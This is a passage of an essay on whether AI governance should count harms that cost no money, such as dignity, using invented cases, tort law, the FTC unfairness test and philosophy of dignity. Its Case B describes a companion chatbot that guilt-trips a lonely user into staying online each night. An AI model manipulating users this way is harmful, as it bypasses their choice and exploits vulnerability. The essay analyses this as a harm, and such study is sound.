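# Dignity or Measurable Loss: How AI Governance Should Count Harms That Cost No Money

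## What it means to be harmed without losing money

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company policies and public registers that societies use to try to limit the damage AI systems do. It depends on first deciding what counts as damage. Deaths, injuries and financial losses are fairly easy to count, and hardly anyone disputes that they should be included. It is harder to count humiliation, the loss of control over one's own face, or the harm done by a program that plays on someone's loneliness. Lawyers faced this difficulty long before AI, in disputes over intrusive photographers and trespassing neighbours. Their answers fall into three broad groups: counting only measurable loss, protecting personal dignity, or giving people something like property in their own likeness.

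Three invented cases show where these answers part.

In Case A, a nurse's colleague copies her photograph from a hospital web page and puts it through a nudification app, which uses AI to make a clothed person in a picture appear naked. The image spreads through the ward's group chat. The nurse keeps her job and loses no pay.

In Case B, a lonely man spends his evenings with a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend or partner. Whenever he types that he is going to bed, the chatbot sends a message that makes him feel guilty about leaving, and he usually stays another hour. He is on the free plan, so the extra hours cost him no money.

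In Case C, an advertising agency clones an actor's voice from old recordings and uses the clone in a radio advertisement. The agency would have hired him if it had not had the clone, so he loses the fee.

Only the actor can put a figure on his harm. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part I*, an advocacy group's analysis of AI copies of real people, divides the harms they cause into commercial, dignitary and democratic ones. The actor's harm is mainly commercial and the nurse's is dignitary. Democratic harms, such as the spread of disinformation, affect the public at large. The scheme doesn't cover the man in case B, because the chatbot doesn't copy a real person.

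Real cases seldom involve only harms that cost no money. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) cites earlier research on private individuals whose faces appeared in sexual deepfakes, realistic images and recordings of real people made or altered with AI. Those individuals suffered at work and when they looked for jobs. In the Dutch welfare fraud affair, a risk prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI risk, records both financial losses and unequal treatment among the results. When the two kinds of harm occur together, the financial loss can draw attention to the whole case. Cases A and B artificially exclude financial loss so that we have to ask whether anything else counts.

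### Harm, wrong and loss

Harm, in its ordinary sense, is a change for the worse in how someone's life goes. *AI Harmonics* offers a typical working definition of AI harm as the negative physical, psychological, social or economic effects that have actually followed from the use or misuse of a system. A wrong, by contrast, is a violation of someone's right, which may or may not leave that person worse off.

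People can suffer a loss without being wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* discusses a careless defendant who damages the only bridge to an island. The island's shops lose customers, but the shopkeepers do not own the bridge, and the common law (the legal tradition that descends from England's) generally awards them nothing. Theorists disagree about why. Rights-based theorists reason that the defendant violated only the bridge owner's right. Economic theorists argue that the customers will spend their money elsewhere, so society as a whole is no poorer. The actor's agent in case C, who loses a commission because the actor's voice was cloned, is in the same position as the shopkeepers.

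The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Harvey F. Jacque and Lois C. Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (1997) concerned a wrong without a measurable loss. Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home to a neighbour of the Jacques, a retired farming couple. The only road had a sharp bend and was covered in up to seven feet of snow. The Jacques repeatedly refused to let the company cross their field, but its employees ploughed a path through the snow and hauled the home across anyway. The jury found no loss to compensate, but awarded one dollar to mark the violation and $100,000 to punish it. Two lower courts rejected the $100,000, reasoning that punishment requires a compensable loss, but the supreme court restored it.

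The court held that the Jacques had suffered actual harm, "regardless of whether that harm can be measured in mere dollars", because they had lost the power to keep others off their land. A court can reach the same judgment whether it describes such a case as a wrong that did no harm or as a wrong that is itself a harm. The description matters more for a public register of AI harms, because under the first one case A might never qualify for an entry unless the nurse could also show distress. The model rules for European private law that Brüggemeier (2011) reprints in *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) Book VI* allow the second description. They treat as damage any "loss, whether economic or non-economic, or injury" that results from the violation of a right.

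Economic loss is harm that someone can state as money lost or not earned. *Non-Pecuniary Loss* (Wurmnest, 2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, explains that a court can assess such loss by objective criteria, without asking how the injured person feels. Non-material damage, the usual European term for the rest, is defined only as harm that is not financial, and includes distress and loss of control over personal data. Wurmnest also notes that new markets keep changing what people can price, which moves the boundary between the two. If advertisers began to buy licences for the voices of ordinary people, someone whose voice was cloned without permission would lose a licence fee, whereas today they lose no money.

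Dignity is the most contested of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* separates four families of meaning: composed bearing, living up to standards of conduct, high rank, and the unearned worth or status that all human beings share equally. Lawyers who speak of human dignity usually mean the last of these. A dignitary harm is therefore an injury to a person's standing as someone whom others must respect, whether or not it costs money. This injury is distinct from hurt feelings. If the nurse never learns about the picture, she feels no distress, but her colleagues have still treated her as a thing to pass around. A fair but harsh review, on the other hand, can humiliate someone without injuring their standing.

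A property right is the right to control how a thing is used and to keep others away from it, generally with the power to sell or license that control. The Wisconsin Supreme Court borrowed the legal scholar Felix Cohen's description of property as a label addressed to the world that reads "Keep off X unless you have my permission", with the state's endorsement at the bottom.

A civil claim is a case that the injured person, not the state, brings against the alleged wrongdoer. In common-law countries, the claimant wins by showing that each element of the wrong is more likely than not. An injunction is a court order to stop an act or not to repeat it. Damages are money that the court orders the defendant to pay the claimant, usually to make up for a loss, but the Jacques' case shows that courts can also award them to mark a violation or punish it.

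### Two questions inside one contrast

A legal system does not have to choose between dignity and measurable loss, because they bear on two separate questions, and every combination of answers exists. The first question is whether the right rests on the person's dignity or on their property. The second is whether the claimant must show a loss to get any remedy from the court.

| | No loss needed | Loss, or something to lose, needed |
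|---|---|---|
| **Right rests on property** | Trespass on land | A right of publicity limited to likenesses with commercial value |
| **Right rests on dignity** | A German injunction to protect personality | Compensation under EU data protection law |

Trespass fits the simple contrast between dignity and measurable loss least well, because people tend to associate property with money. When Steenberg's assistant manager asked Harvey Jacque how much he wanted for permission to cross his land, Jacque answered that it was not a question of money. He was legally entitled to refuse, since an owner may deny entry for any reason. Anyone who enters anyway violates that right, even if the field is undamaged.

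The right of publicity also resembles property, but it can work quite differently. It is a right in US state law to control the use, usually commercial, of one's name, image or voice. Mullins, in *New Fame in a New Ballgame*, describes it as exclusive but assignable, meaning that the holder can transfer it. Under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Unauthorized use of name or likeness* (2021), only a person whose name or likeness "has commercial value" may sue, and only over a commercial or advertising use. The plaintiff must have something to lose, rather than prove a loss, but this shuts out many of the same people that a loss requirement would. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to the state laws, commercial value means a valuable interest that someone has built up by investing time, effort and money. The actor probably has such an interest, but the nurse almost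 certainly does not. A ward's group chat is also not an advertisement, so the statute gives her neither money nor an injunction.

She would do better in Germany. Wurmnest recounts that German courts extended the protection of personality on the basis of human rights, after the mass media had exposed gaps in the older law. A claimant who wants a German court to forbid a degrading picture has to show an unlawful violation and a danger that it will continue or recur, but not that it cost her anything.

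EU data protection law belongs in the last cell, with some qualification. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is framed as protecting fundamental rights, which puts it much closer to dignity than to property, but the harms it lists include financial loss. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered its compensation rule in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate the population's political leanings from social and demographic data, and it had attributed to one man a strong affinity with a particular party. The company never shared this with anyone, but he was offended and upset, felt exposed, and asked for €1,000. The court held that a claimant can be compensated only for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, not for the breach alone. That damage can be non-material and need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

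The same man also asked the Austrian courts for an injunction against the processing of his data, and he won it at every level, while his claim for money was failing. The same facts therefore fall on both sides of the grid's vertical line, depending on whether he asks for an injunction or for money. In Pennsylvania, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, the older privacy claim for taking someone's likeness does not require commercial value. So we cannot use the basis of a right to infer what its holder has to prove. Legislators choose the two separately, and they can require different proof for an injunction than for a payment.

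Case B doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells. The company has taken nothing the man owns, and he has lost no money. If it has wronged him, it did so by manipulating him, that is, by bypassing his capacity to decide instead of giving him reasons. Whether manipulation violates a right, and which one, is much less settled than the status of the nurse's photograph.

### What happens to harms that nobody counts

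When a court chooses which harms to count, it decides one dispute, but the same choice in AI governance determines which harms regulators and companies can detect. This happens at three points.

One is the risk threshold, the level of expected harm at which a developer or regulator has to act. Suppose a regulator estimates a product's harm by multiplying the number of people affected by their average financial loss. For the app in case A, the estimate is zero whether there are ten victims or ten million. More data will not correct it, because the error comes from measuring harm in money.

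Incident reports have a related weakness. If the reporting form covers only deaths, injuries and property damage, the chatbot's operator has nothing to enter for case B. Nobody reading the register later will find a pattern, and the missing entries will look like evidence that the problem is rare.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, works by giving people a reason to avoid causing harm. Steenberg's assistant manager was fined $30 for trespass, and the company otherwise faced only a one-dollar award. The Wisconsin Supreme Court asked what would then keep the company from concluding that trespass was more profitable than obeying the law. A chatbot company whose users stay longer out of guilt could make the same calculation, and if those users were on a free plan, it would not face even a $30 penalty.

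*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that harms a tiered system would classify as "minimal" risk can be serious for the people who suffer them, and it calls for those most affected to take part in the regulatory discussion. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of US state documents on AI, found that these documents are most specific when they name harms and vulnerable groups. Washington's report, for example, connects AI governance with sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), hiring errors and discrimination in banking. The documents give less detail on how to measure a harm, where to take a complaint, or who must put things right.

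Leaving a harm out can also be deliberate. Wurmnest explains that some European legal systems restrict payment for non-financial harm because they fear unlimited liability and because such harm is hard to measure. Both worries also apply to AI systems with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will feel insulted or pressured on any given day. A register that recorded every such feeling would make the nurse's case about as easy to miss as a register with no field for it.

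## The case for counting only measurable loss

People who want AI governance to count only measurable loss share this fear of unlimited liability. Besides money, most of them count deaths, injuries and illness, which doctors can record and which usually lead to bills and lost wages. They would count the actor's fee in case C, but not the nurse's humiliation in case A or the lonely man's guilt in case B.

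The main attraction of counting only measurable loss is that it makes liability easier to predict. An agency that clones an actor's voice can find out what such actors charge and work out roughly what a lawsuit would cost. It's much harder to guess what a court would award a nurse depicted in a fake nude picture that colleagues passed around. Insurers set a premium by multiplying the chance of a claim by its likely size, and they estimate both from past claims. If awards for humiliation vary widely between juries, an insurer will add a large margin or exclude the risk, and a small developer may be unable to get cover.

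Measuring harm in money lets regulators compare cases. A regulator can see that a $3 million billing fraud is worse than a $300,000 one, but it has no agreed way to rank either against 10,000 degrading pictures. Legislators in California and New York defined AI catastrophes by casualties and dollars of damage. Financial losses are also harder to fake than distress, because a regulator can check them against pay slips and invoices but must rely on the claimant's word for how upset she was.

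Several US statutes let people claim a fixed sum for each violation without proving any loss. In *TransUnion and Concrete Harm*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues (2022) argue that such sums reward lawyers for hunting for technical violations. Under one such statute, Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a people-search website, because his profile wrongly described him as a wealthy married man with children and a graduate degree. He sought $1,000 per violation for a nationwide class, which could have come to billions of dollars. Robins alleged that the errors had hurt his job prospects, but the other class members would not have had to show any similar harm. Pincus and colleagues welcome *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required everyone who claims damages in federal court to show concrete harm.

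Supporters also want to limit officials' power to punish conduct that merely offends. Mufarrige (2026), who directs consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues in *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits* that government is never better placed than consumers to make decisions about their lives. He wants the agency's enforcement to rest on empirical evidence of both injuries and benefits. The think tank TechFreedom (2022) urged the FTC to leave "subjective harms" out of its general rules, because writing such rules requires policy judgments that belong to Congress. It would still let the agency pursue these harms case by case.

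Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a similar argument about the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by US state legislators, asking legislators to avoid moral panic and address documented harms. Documented harms can include ones that nobody has priced. For example, a sleep clinic could document how late-night chatbot use affects people without estimating a financial loss.

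### How liability puts a price on harm

The economic theory of liability treats damages as a price on causing harm. Suppose a developer cares only about profit and could pay for a precaution. If nobody can sue, the developer won't take the precaution, because it would bear the cost while other people bear the harm. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, the developer will take the precaution whenever that costs less than the liability it avoids. When damages equal the harm, this is also the best choice for society, because money is spent on prevention only where it prevents a greater loss. No regulator has to tell the developer which precautions to take, which is useful because the developer usually knows its product better.

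The American judge Learned Hand used the same comparison to define carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a defendant who skipped a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a company runs an image generator and could add a filter that blocks requests to undress real people. Without the filter, users make nude pictures of 10,000 people a year. The filter would prevent all of these pictures and cost $1 million a year. The company's expected liability is the number of victims, times the chance that a victim sues and wins, times the damages per victim. All the figures are invented.

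| Harm counted per victim | Chance that a victim sues and wins | Expected liability | Is the filter cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $0 | No |
| $0 | 5% | $0 | No |
| $500 | 100% | $5 million | Yes |
| $500 | 5% | $250,000 | No |

If the law values the harm at zero, the company has no financial reason to install the filter except to protect its reputation. If the law values the harm at $500 per victim and the company is certain to pay, the filter saves it $4 million. If only one victim in twenty sues and wins, the filter again costs more than it saves, although the victims are no better off. The filter breaks even when the company expects one victim in five to succeed.

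A low chance of being sued is realistic because some victims never learn that the picture exists, others cannot find out which company's product made it, and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $500. Economists usually propose to correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance that the company pays. Here that gives $500 ÷ 0.05, or $10,000 for each successful claim, and brings the expected liability back to $5 million. But each successful claimant then receives twenty times her loss, which is close to what the Chamber of Commerce complains about. The correction also has no effect if the harm counts as zero.

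The theory requires the developer to pay for all the harm, including the part that is hard to measure, so it does not by itself support counting only measurable loss. Anyone who wants to leave out the hard-to-measure part must also claim that courts would price it so badly that zero is the better estimate.

This claim looks weak in the filter example. If every victim recovers damages, any award above $100 each would make the company install the filter, so a court could undervalue the $500 harm by almost four-fifths and the company would still make the right choice. The claim is stronger for slight harms. Suppose the filter instead blocked unflattering cartoons that do 10,000 people $5 of harm each. If a court awarded each of them $500, the company would spend $1 million to prevent $50,000 of harm, and its users would lose the cartoons.

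### The Federal Trade Commission's unfairness test

The FTC has used a loss-based test for more than four decades. Its governing statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in 1964 the commission listed three signs of unfairness: injury to consumers, violation of public policy, and unethical conduct. In a speech published by the FTC (2003), Howard Beales, then the agency's consumer protection director, said it had misused its power over unfair practices in the 1970s to legislate against supposed violations of public policy. In the best-known episode, recalled in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the agency proposed in 1978 to limit television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programmes. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board wrote that this would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

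When two senators asked how far the unfairness power reached, the FTC commissioners replied with a policy statement in 1980. An injury makes a practice unfair only if it passes three tests:

- It is substantial.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The commissioners stopped treating unethical conduct as a separate ground, reasoning that truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy. Congress wrote the three-part test into the statute in 1994.

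The commissioners wrote that a substantial injury usually involves money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. Emotional impact and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Their example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. In two footnotes, they softened this position by accepting that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and that emotional effects might count in an extreme case "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated". For comparison, they cited a federal law against debt collectors who harass people with late-night telephone calls.

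The man in case B has a stronger claim under this test than one might expect. The commissioners said they mostly act against sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free choice, and they cited a dance studio whose sales teams would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. A chatbot that makes its user feel guilty about going to bed is a milder version of this, and it is hard to see how the guilt benefits him. But he would have difficulty showing substantial injury, because he has lost only time and sleep, while the dance studio was selling something. He would need evidence that the lost sleep damages his health, or the commission would have to add up the lost evenings of many users and judge the total substantial.

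The nurse could not have avoided her injury either, since she never used the app, but most of it is of a kind the commissioners said would not ordinarily count. Congress addressed intimate images in a separate statute, the Take It Down Act. According to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), victims can complain to the agency if a platform has not removed a reported image within 48 hours. They do not have to show how much loss the image caused them.

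### How the agency has treated AI products

The FTC applied the unfairness test to an AI product in December 2025, when it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Under its previous leadership, the commission had objected to a Rytr service that could produce large numbers of detailed consumer reviews without regard for accuracy, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering it. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new commissioners found that the complaint had not adequately alleged any injury to consumers, "much less substantial injury". The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners added that it described a legitimate use of the service, drafting a review for the customer to edit, despite claiming that the service had almost none.

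The commissioners objected that nobody had shown any harm, so they did not rule on intangible harm. Their motives were also partly political. They cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The AI cases that the FTC brought in 2025 mostly concerned false advertising. It accused Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" to small businesses, of making false promises about profits and refunds, and said some customers lost as much as $250,000. Mufarrige's *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) describe another case, against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. In the company's own tests, the detector was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing.

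Both were deception cases, in which the agency must show that a claim would mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, but does not have to prove a substantial injury. If the company in case B had advertised its chatbot as good for sleep, the lonely man would have a much easier case, even though his evenings would have been the same.

*The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an article by lawyers in Mondaq, concluded that the agency had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. But the agency has not abandoned harms that are hard to quantify. *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop*, the law firm Kelley Drye's report on the event that Mufarrige closed, points to recent data security cases in which the commission relied on unfairness without a precise figure for the injury. The agency has also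 ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems whose designers suppress accurate answers, for instance to satisfy what the agency regards as ideological state laws. Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, supported parts of the proposal but warned that it would depart from the 1980 statement if the commission ever based it on unfairness. A slanted answer would be about as hard to put a price on as a humiliating picture, so officials who insist on measured injury in other fields are evidently sometimes tempted to act without it.

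The agency became more active that October, when it subpoenaed two AI developers, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An investigation comes before any finding of injury, so these steps do not yet show which harms the commission will count.

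### Putting a price on what nobody sells

Critics reply that a harm is not zero just because nobody has measured it. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove make this argument in an article whose abstract appears in TeachPrivacy's *Privacy Harms*. They argue that many privacy violations cause only frustration or inconvenience, but that these small harms add up because they affect so many people. The FTC commissioners also accepted, in their 1980 footnote, that small harms to many people add up. The remaining dispute is whether frustration should count at all.

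Citron and Solove concede part of the Chamber of Commerce's case. When a violation affects tens of millions of people, even small damages could bankrupt a company while giving each person little of value. They conclude that courts should drop the harm requirement when it is irrelevant to the purpose of the lawsuit, as it often is, and should choose remedies that fit that purpose.

Leaving out unmeasured harm also biases any comparison of harms with benefits. At the FTC's workshop, the economist Alessandro Acquisti observed that regulators have to weigh largely intangible privacy harms against benefits that are easy to measure. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* reports that another speaker, Nils Wernerfelt, found that Apple's limits on tracking by apps had raised the median advertiser's cost of winning a customer by 37%. What people gain when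 apps stop tracking them is much harder to quantify.

One way economists value things that nobody sells is to look at what people do in a related market. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Governments use such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. Speakers at the workshop suggested similar substitutes for the harm of data breaches, such as the price of identity protection services. These capture the fear of fraud reasonably well, but they would not help value the harm to the nurse, because no service she could buy would undo her colleagues having seen the picture.

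The alternative is to ask people directly, in a survey or in an experiment with real money. Surveys can cover any harm, but respondents lose nothing by exaggerating, and many have never thought about the question.

Researchers who ask people to value a harm must also choose whether to ask for the most they would pay to avoid it or the least they would accept to put up with it. For many ordinary goods the two answers should be close, but for harms like the nurse's they can be far apart, for several reasons. Her income limits what she can pay, but not how much she could require as compensation. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Money can't buy a substitute for her colleagues' respect, as it can for a broken phone. And some people refuse any sum, as Harvey Jacque did when Steenberg's manager asked him to name a price for crossing his field.

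Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein measured the gap in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), a survey of Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. Suppose the harm to each of the 10,000 victims in the filter example were worth a year of such payments. The total would be $600,000 at $5 a month and $9.6 million at $80 a month, so the $1 million filter would be worth buying only at the higher figure.

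The gap appears in real choices as well as hypothetical ones. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. Some received a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous and could swap it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups therefore chose between an extra $2 and anonymity. About 52% of the first group kept the anonymous card, but only about 10% of the second group switched to it.

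These results weaken an argument Mufarrige mentions in his March speech, that people seem to place little economic value on privacy because they give up personal information for small sums. Many people online are in the position of the shoppers who started with the $12 card, since companies collect their data unless they take steps to prevent it. The low price they accept may partly reflect that starting point. Averages can also mislead, because a median can entirely miss a fairly small group of consumers with strong preferences. Daniel Wood, an FTC economist, told the workshop that such a group accounts for a disproportionate share of the total value that people place on privacy.

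Economists cannot use a survey technique to decide whether to ask the nurse what she would pay to stop the picture or what she would accept to allow it. The first question is appropriate only if her colleague is free to make the picture, and the second only if she is already entitled to forbid it. An economist therefore needs to know who holds the right before putting a figure on the harm, and cannot then use that figure to show that the nurse has no right.

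## The case for dignity as the basis of harm

Supporters of dignity answer the question that economists cannot settle with a survey. They hold that the nurse may forbid the picture because she is a person, whatever she would pay or accept for it. They usually start from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 distinguished what has a price from what has dignity. The literature review *Dignity in the care of older people* explains that Kant thought anything with a price can be exchanged for something else, but that some things are beyond price and cannot be exchanged.

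In case C, the agency can largely make up for the actor's loss by paying his usual fee, but no payment could do the same for the nurse's loss of standing on the ward. Kant held that human beings have dignity because they can reason and choose their own ends, and concluded that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The hospital uses the nurse as a means of treating its patients, but not merely as a means, because she agreed to the job and can resign. Her colleague, however, used her to amuse the ward and gave her no say.

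Kant's distinction explains why someone who refuses to name a price, as Harvey Jacque did, need not be confused or bluffing. Kant claims that dignity has no price, not that its price is infinite, so his view does not imply that a regulator should buy any filter that prevents a single degrading picture, whatever the filter costs. A regulator can infer from his view that zero is the wrong figure for 10,000 nude pictures, but not how much to spend on preventing them.

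Scholars dispute how much of the modern idea of dignity comes from Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Stephen Darwall traces the link between dignity and rights to Samuel Pufendorf, who wrote a century before Kant. Pufendorf thought the last and best answer to an insult was usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". On Darwall's account, dignity is the standing to make demands of others and hold them to account. The nurse uses that standing when she tells her colleague to delete the picture, and if he laughs, he treats her as someone who lacks it.

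### Wronged but no worse off

Many supporters of dignity also claim that one person can wrong another without leaving them worse off. This conflicts with the harm principle, usually credited to John Stuart Mill, that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Edwards warns in *Harm Principles* that writers have defended many different principles under that name, so an objection to one may not apply to the others, depending largely on how each defines harm.

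Case A is a good test if the nurse never learns of the picture, because then nobody can cite her distress as the harm. Her colleagues might share it in the group chat without telling her, or the man who made it might look at it once, alone at home, and delete it.

On the comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The deleted picture does not harm the nurse, because her life goes the same as it would have without it. Whether the shared picture harms her depends on what makes a life go well. If only her experiences count, and her colleagues never show that they have seen it, she is unharmed. If being laughed at by people she trusts is also bad for her, she is worse off even though she doesn't know it.

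The comparative account has a well-known difficulty with backup causes. Suppose a second colleague would have made and shared the same picture an hour later if the first had not. The first colleague has hardly left the nurse worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the second has done nothing, so on this account nobody seems to have harmed her. Such a case is plausible when anyone with a phone can use a nudification app.

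In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different definition for the purposes of criminal law. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that is also a wrong. Interests are the things a person has a stake in, such as health or a good name, so other people can set them back without the person noticing. Feinberg thought that a man is harmed when his acquaintances believe a slander about him, even if he never hears of it. The shared picture harms the nurse in the same way, by damaging her reputation on the ward.

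The deleted picture is harder for Feinberg to explain, because the reputation of the person pictured is intact. Saying that she has an interest in nobody making such pictures of her only restates the right we were trying to explain.

The Canadian philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues from cases of this kind in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Suppose a stranger gets into your house while you are at work, without damaging the lock. He naps in your bed on sheets he brought with him, then leaves without a trace. You never find out, and you are no worse off by any ordinary measure. Ripstein concludes that the stranger has still wronged you, because he had no right to decide who uses your house. If the state may forbid such intrusions, as Ripstein also concludes, then the harm principle is false.

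A defender of the principle can reply that a rule against trespass prevents harm overall, even if this nap caused none, because people would sleep badly if strangers could legally let themselves in. That is a good reason for the rule, but it does not fully explain your complaint against this stranger, which would be about what he did in your house.

Ripstein later described rights over one's body and property as a form of authority, meaning that the owner decides what other people may do with them. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, accepts that this authority can hold even when people use it foolishly, for instance by having a giant squid tattooed across their face. But he thinks the system that gives people this authority still needs a justification, and he finds one in its results, because it may lead to less waste, pettiness and cruelty than the alternatives. On Gardner's view,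 even someone who cares a lot about results could recognise a right that a trespasser can violate without doing any damage.

To extend Ripstein's argument from houses to pictures, we also have to show that the nurse's likeness belongs to her in something like the way her body does. Her colleague did not touch her body or take anything she owned, and the hospital had already published the photograph. The natural argument is that other people meet her through her likeness, so anyone who sees the fake thinks they are looking at her.

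That argument works well for the shared picture but is less convincing for the deleted one, which only its maker saw. If he had only imagined her naked, hardly anyone would want the law to intervene, and it is not obvious why a file that existed for a minute is so different.

The Big Questions' blog post *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015) compares two cases that make it uncomfortable to deny, as some people will, that an undiscovered intrusion is the law's business. In one, a prudish woman is upset because her neighbour owns pornography. In the other, someone hides a camera in a stranger's bedroom and makes sure nobody will ever find it. If only distress counted, the law would have more reason to help the woman than the stranger. The writer's instinct is the reverse, as most people's probably is, though he admits that he finds it hard to justify.

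### Standing in the eyes of others

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron understands dignity as a rank. European societies once reserved a high rank for nobles, and in his view the modern idea of human dignity extends that rank to everyone. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* quotes the phrase Waldron borrowed for this idea, "every man a duke, every woman a queen". People can have a rank that others fail to recognise, as a rightful heir in exile does, so Waldron can hold both that everyone has dignity and that societies must work to establish it.

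In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron applied this idea to posters and publications that denounce whole groups as subhuman or dangerous. He argues that in a decent society, people can go to work or walk down the street assuming that others will treat them as equals. He calls this assurance, and it works best when nobody has to think about it. Such posters attack it by signalling to their targets that they can't rely on their neighbours' respect, and to people who agree with the posters that they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes this from offence, and thinks the law should protect people's standing but not their feelings.

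A nurse needs this kind of assurance to do her job. She must be able to give a junior colleague an instruction and expect him to listen, without wondering whether he is thinking of a picture of her. If she never learns about the picture, she still feels assured, but she is mistaken, because some of the people she relies on have stopped taking her seriously. The picture also harms other women, because any woman in the group chat where it was shared can see that her colleagues would enjoy such an image of her too, and that nobody would object.

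Waldron was writing about attacks on groups, so his argument does not automatically apply to a picture of one person. But Goodyear notes that women are much more likely than men to be victims of deepfakes, and cites research covering 2018 to 2021, before the recent image generators, in which at least 90% of deepfakes were pornography made without consent. A woman who sees what happened to the nurse therefore has some reason to take it as a message about women. Waldron's argument does not cover the deleted picture, because it concerns what the public can see.

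Goodyear, a law professor who wants to revive the right of publicity to address deepfakes, sorts their dignitary harms into three kinds: loss of control, damage to reputation, and ostracism and shame.

To explain loss of control, Goodyear draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in social situations to actors who present a front and keep other things backstage. An ordinary photograph can expose something a person meant to keep private, but it shows something the person did. With a deepfake, someone else also decides what the victim appears to do, and can control their likeness like a puppet. This harm occurs as soon as someone makes the picture, so it is the only harm Goodyear describes that the deleted picture could involve.

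Reputational damage requires an audience, but Goodyear cites philosophical work arguing that viewers can come to associate a person with what a deepfake shows even if they do not trust it. So the nurse's colleagues may think of her differently even though they all know that an app made the picture. He also gives a nonsexual example, in which a high school's athletic director faked a recording of the principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs, and the principal was briefly suspended.

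Victims suffer ostracism when others look down on them, and shame when they begin to see themselves the same way. One woman told *Vogue* that deepfakes of her had made her so ashamed that she gave up writing. The nurse who never learns of the picture escapes the shame, but she may still be ostracized, since her colleagues can stop inviting her to things without telling her why.

Goodyear thinks these harms belong together because each tends to lead to the next, and that sharing a deepfake does much more damage than making it. He also discusses a challenge from the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, who asks whether societies could reduce the harm by attaching less stigma to nudity. Less stigma would presumably reduce shame and damage to reputations. But someone would still have used the nurse's body as a joke without asking her, so loss of control is the most basic of the three harms. The other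 two are easier to observe and can also cost money, so people who count only measurable loss would record some of their effects.

### Whether dignity adds anything

Critics have long doubted that the word "dignity" means anything definite. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept" that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Autonomy is a person's capacity to run their own life, and in medicine respecting it mostly means asking for consent. Macklin's challenge is to name something we would lose by dropping the word "dignity". Once we have said that the colleague made and shared a sexual picture of the nurse without her consent, saying that he also violated her dignity seems to add only solemnity.

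The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), arguing that dignity is relative, fungible and often harmful. It is relative because people disagree about what is undignified; one conservative bioethicist objected to licking ice cream in public. It is fungible because people trade it for other goods. *Pinker on Dignity* (2008), a blog post, quotes his examples, which include climbing out of a small car, a search at airport security and a colonoscopy. If he is right, Kant was wrong to hold that dignity can't be exchanged for anything else, because most people give it up for quite little in return.

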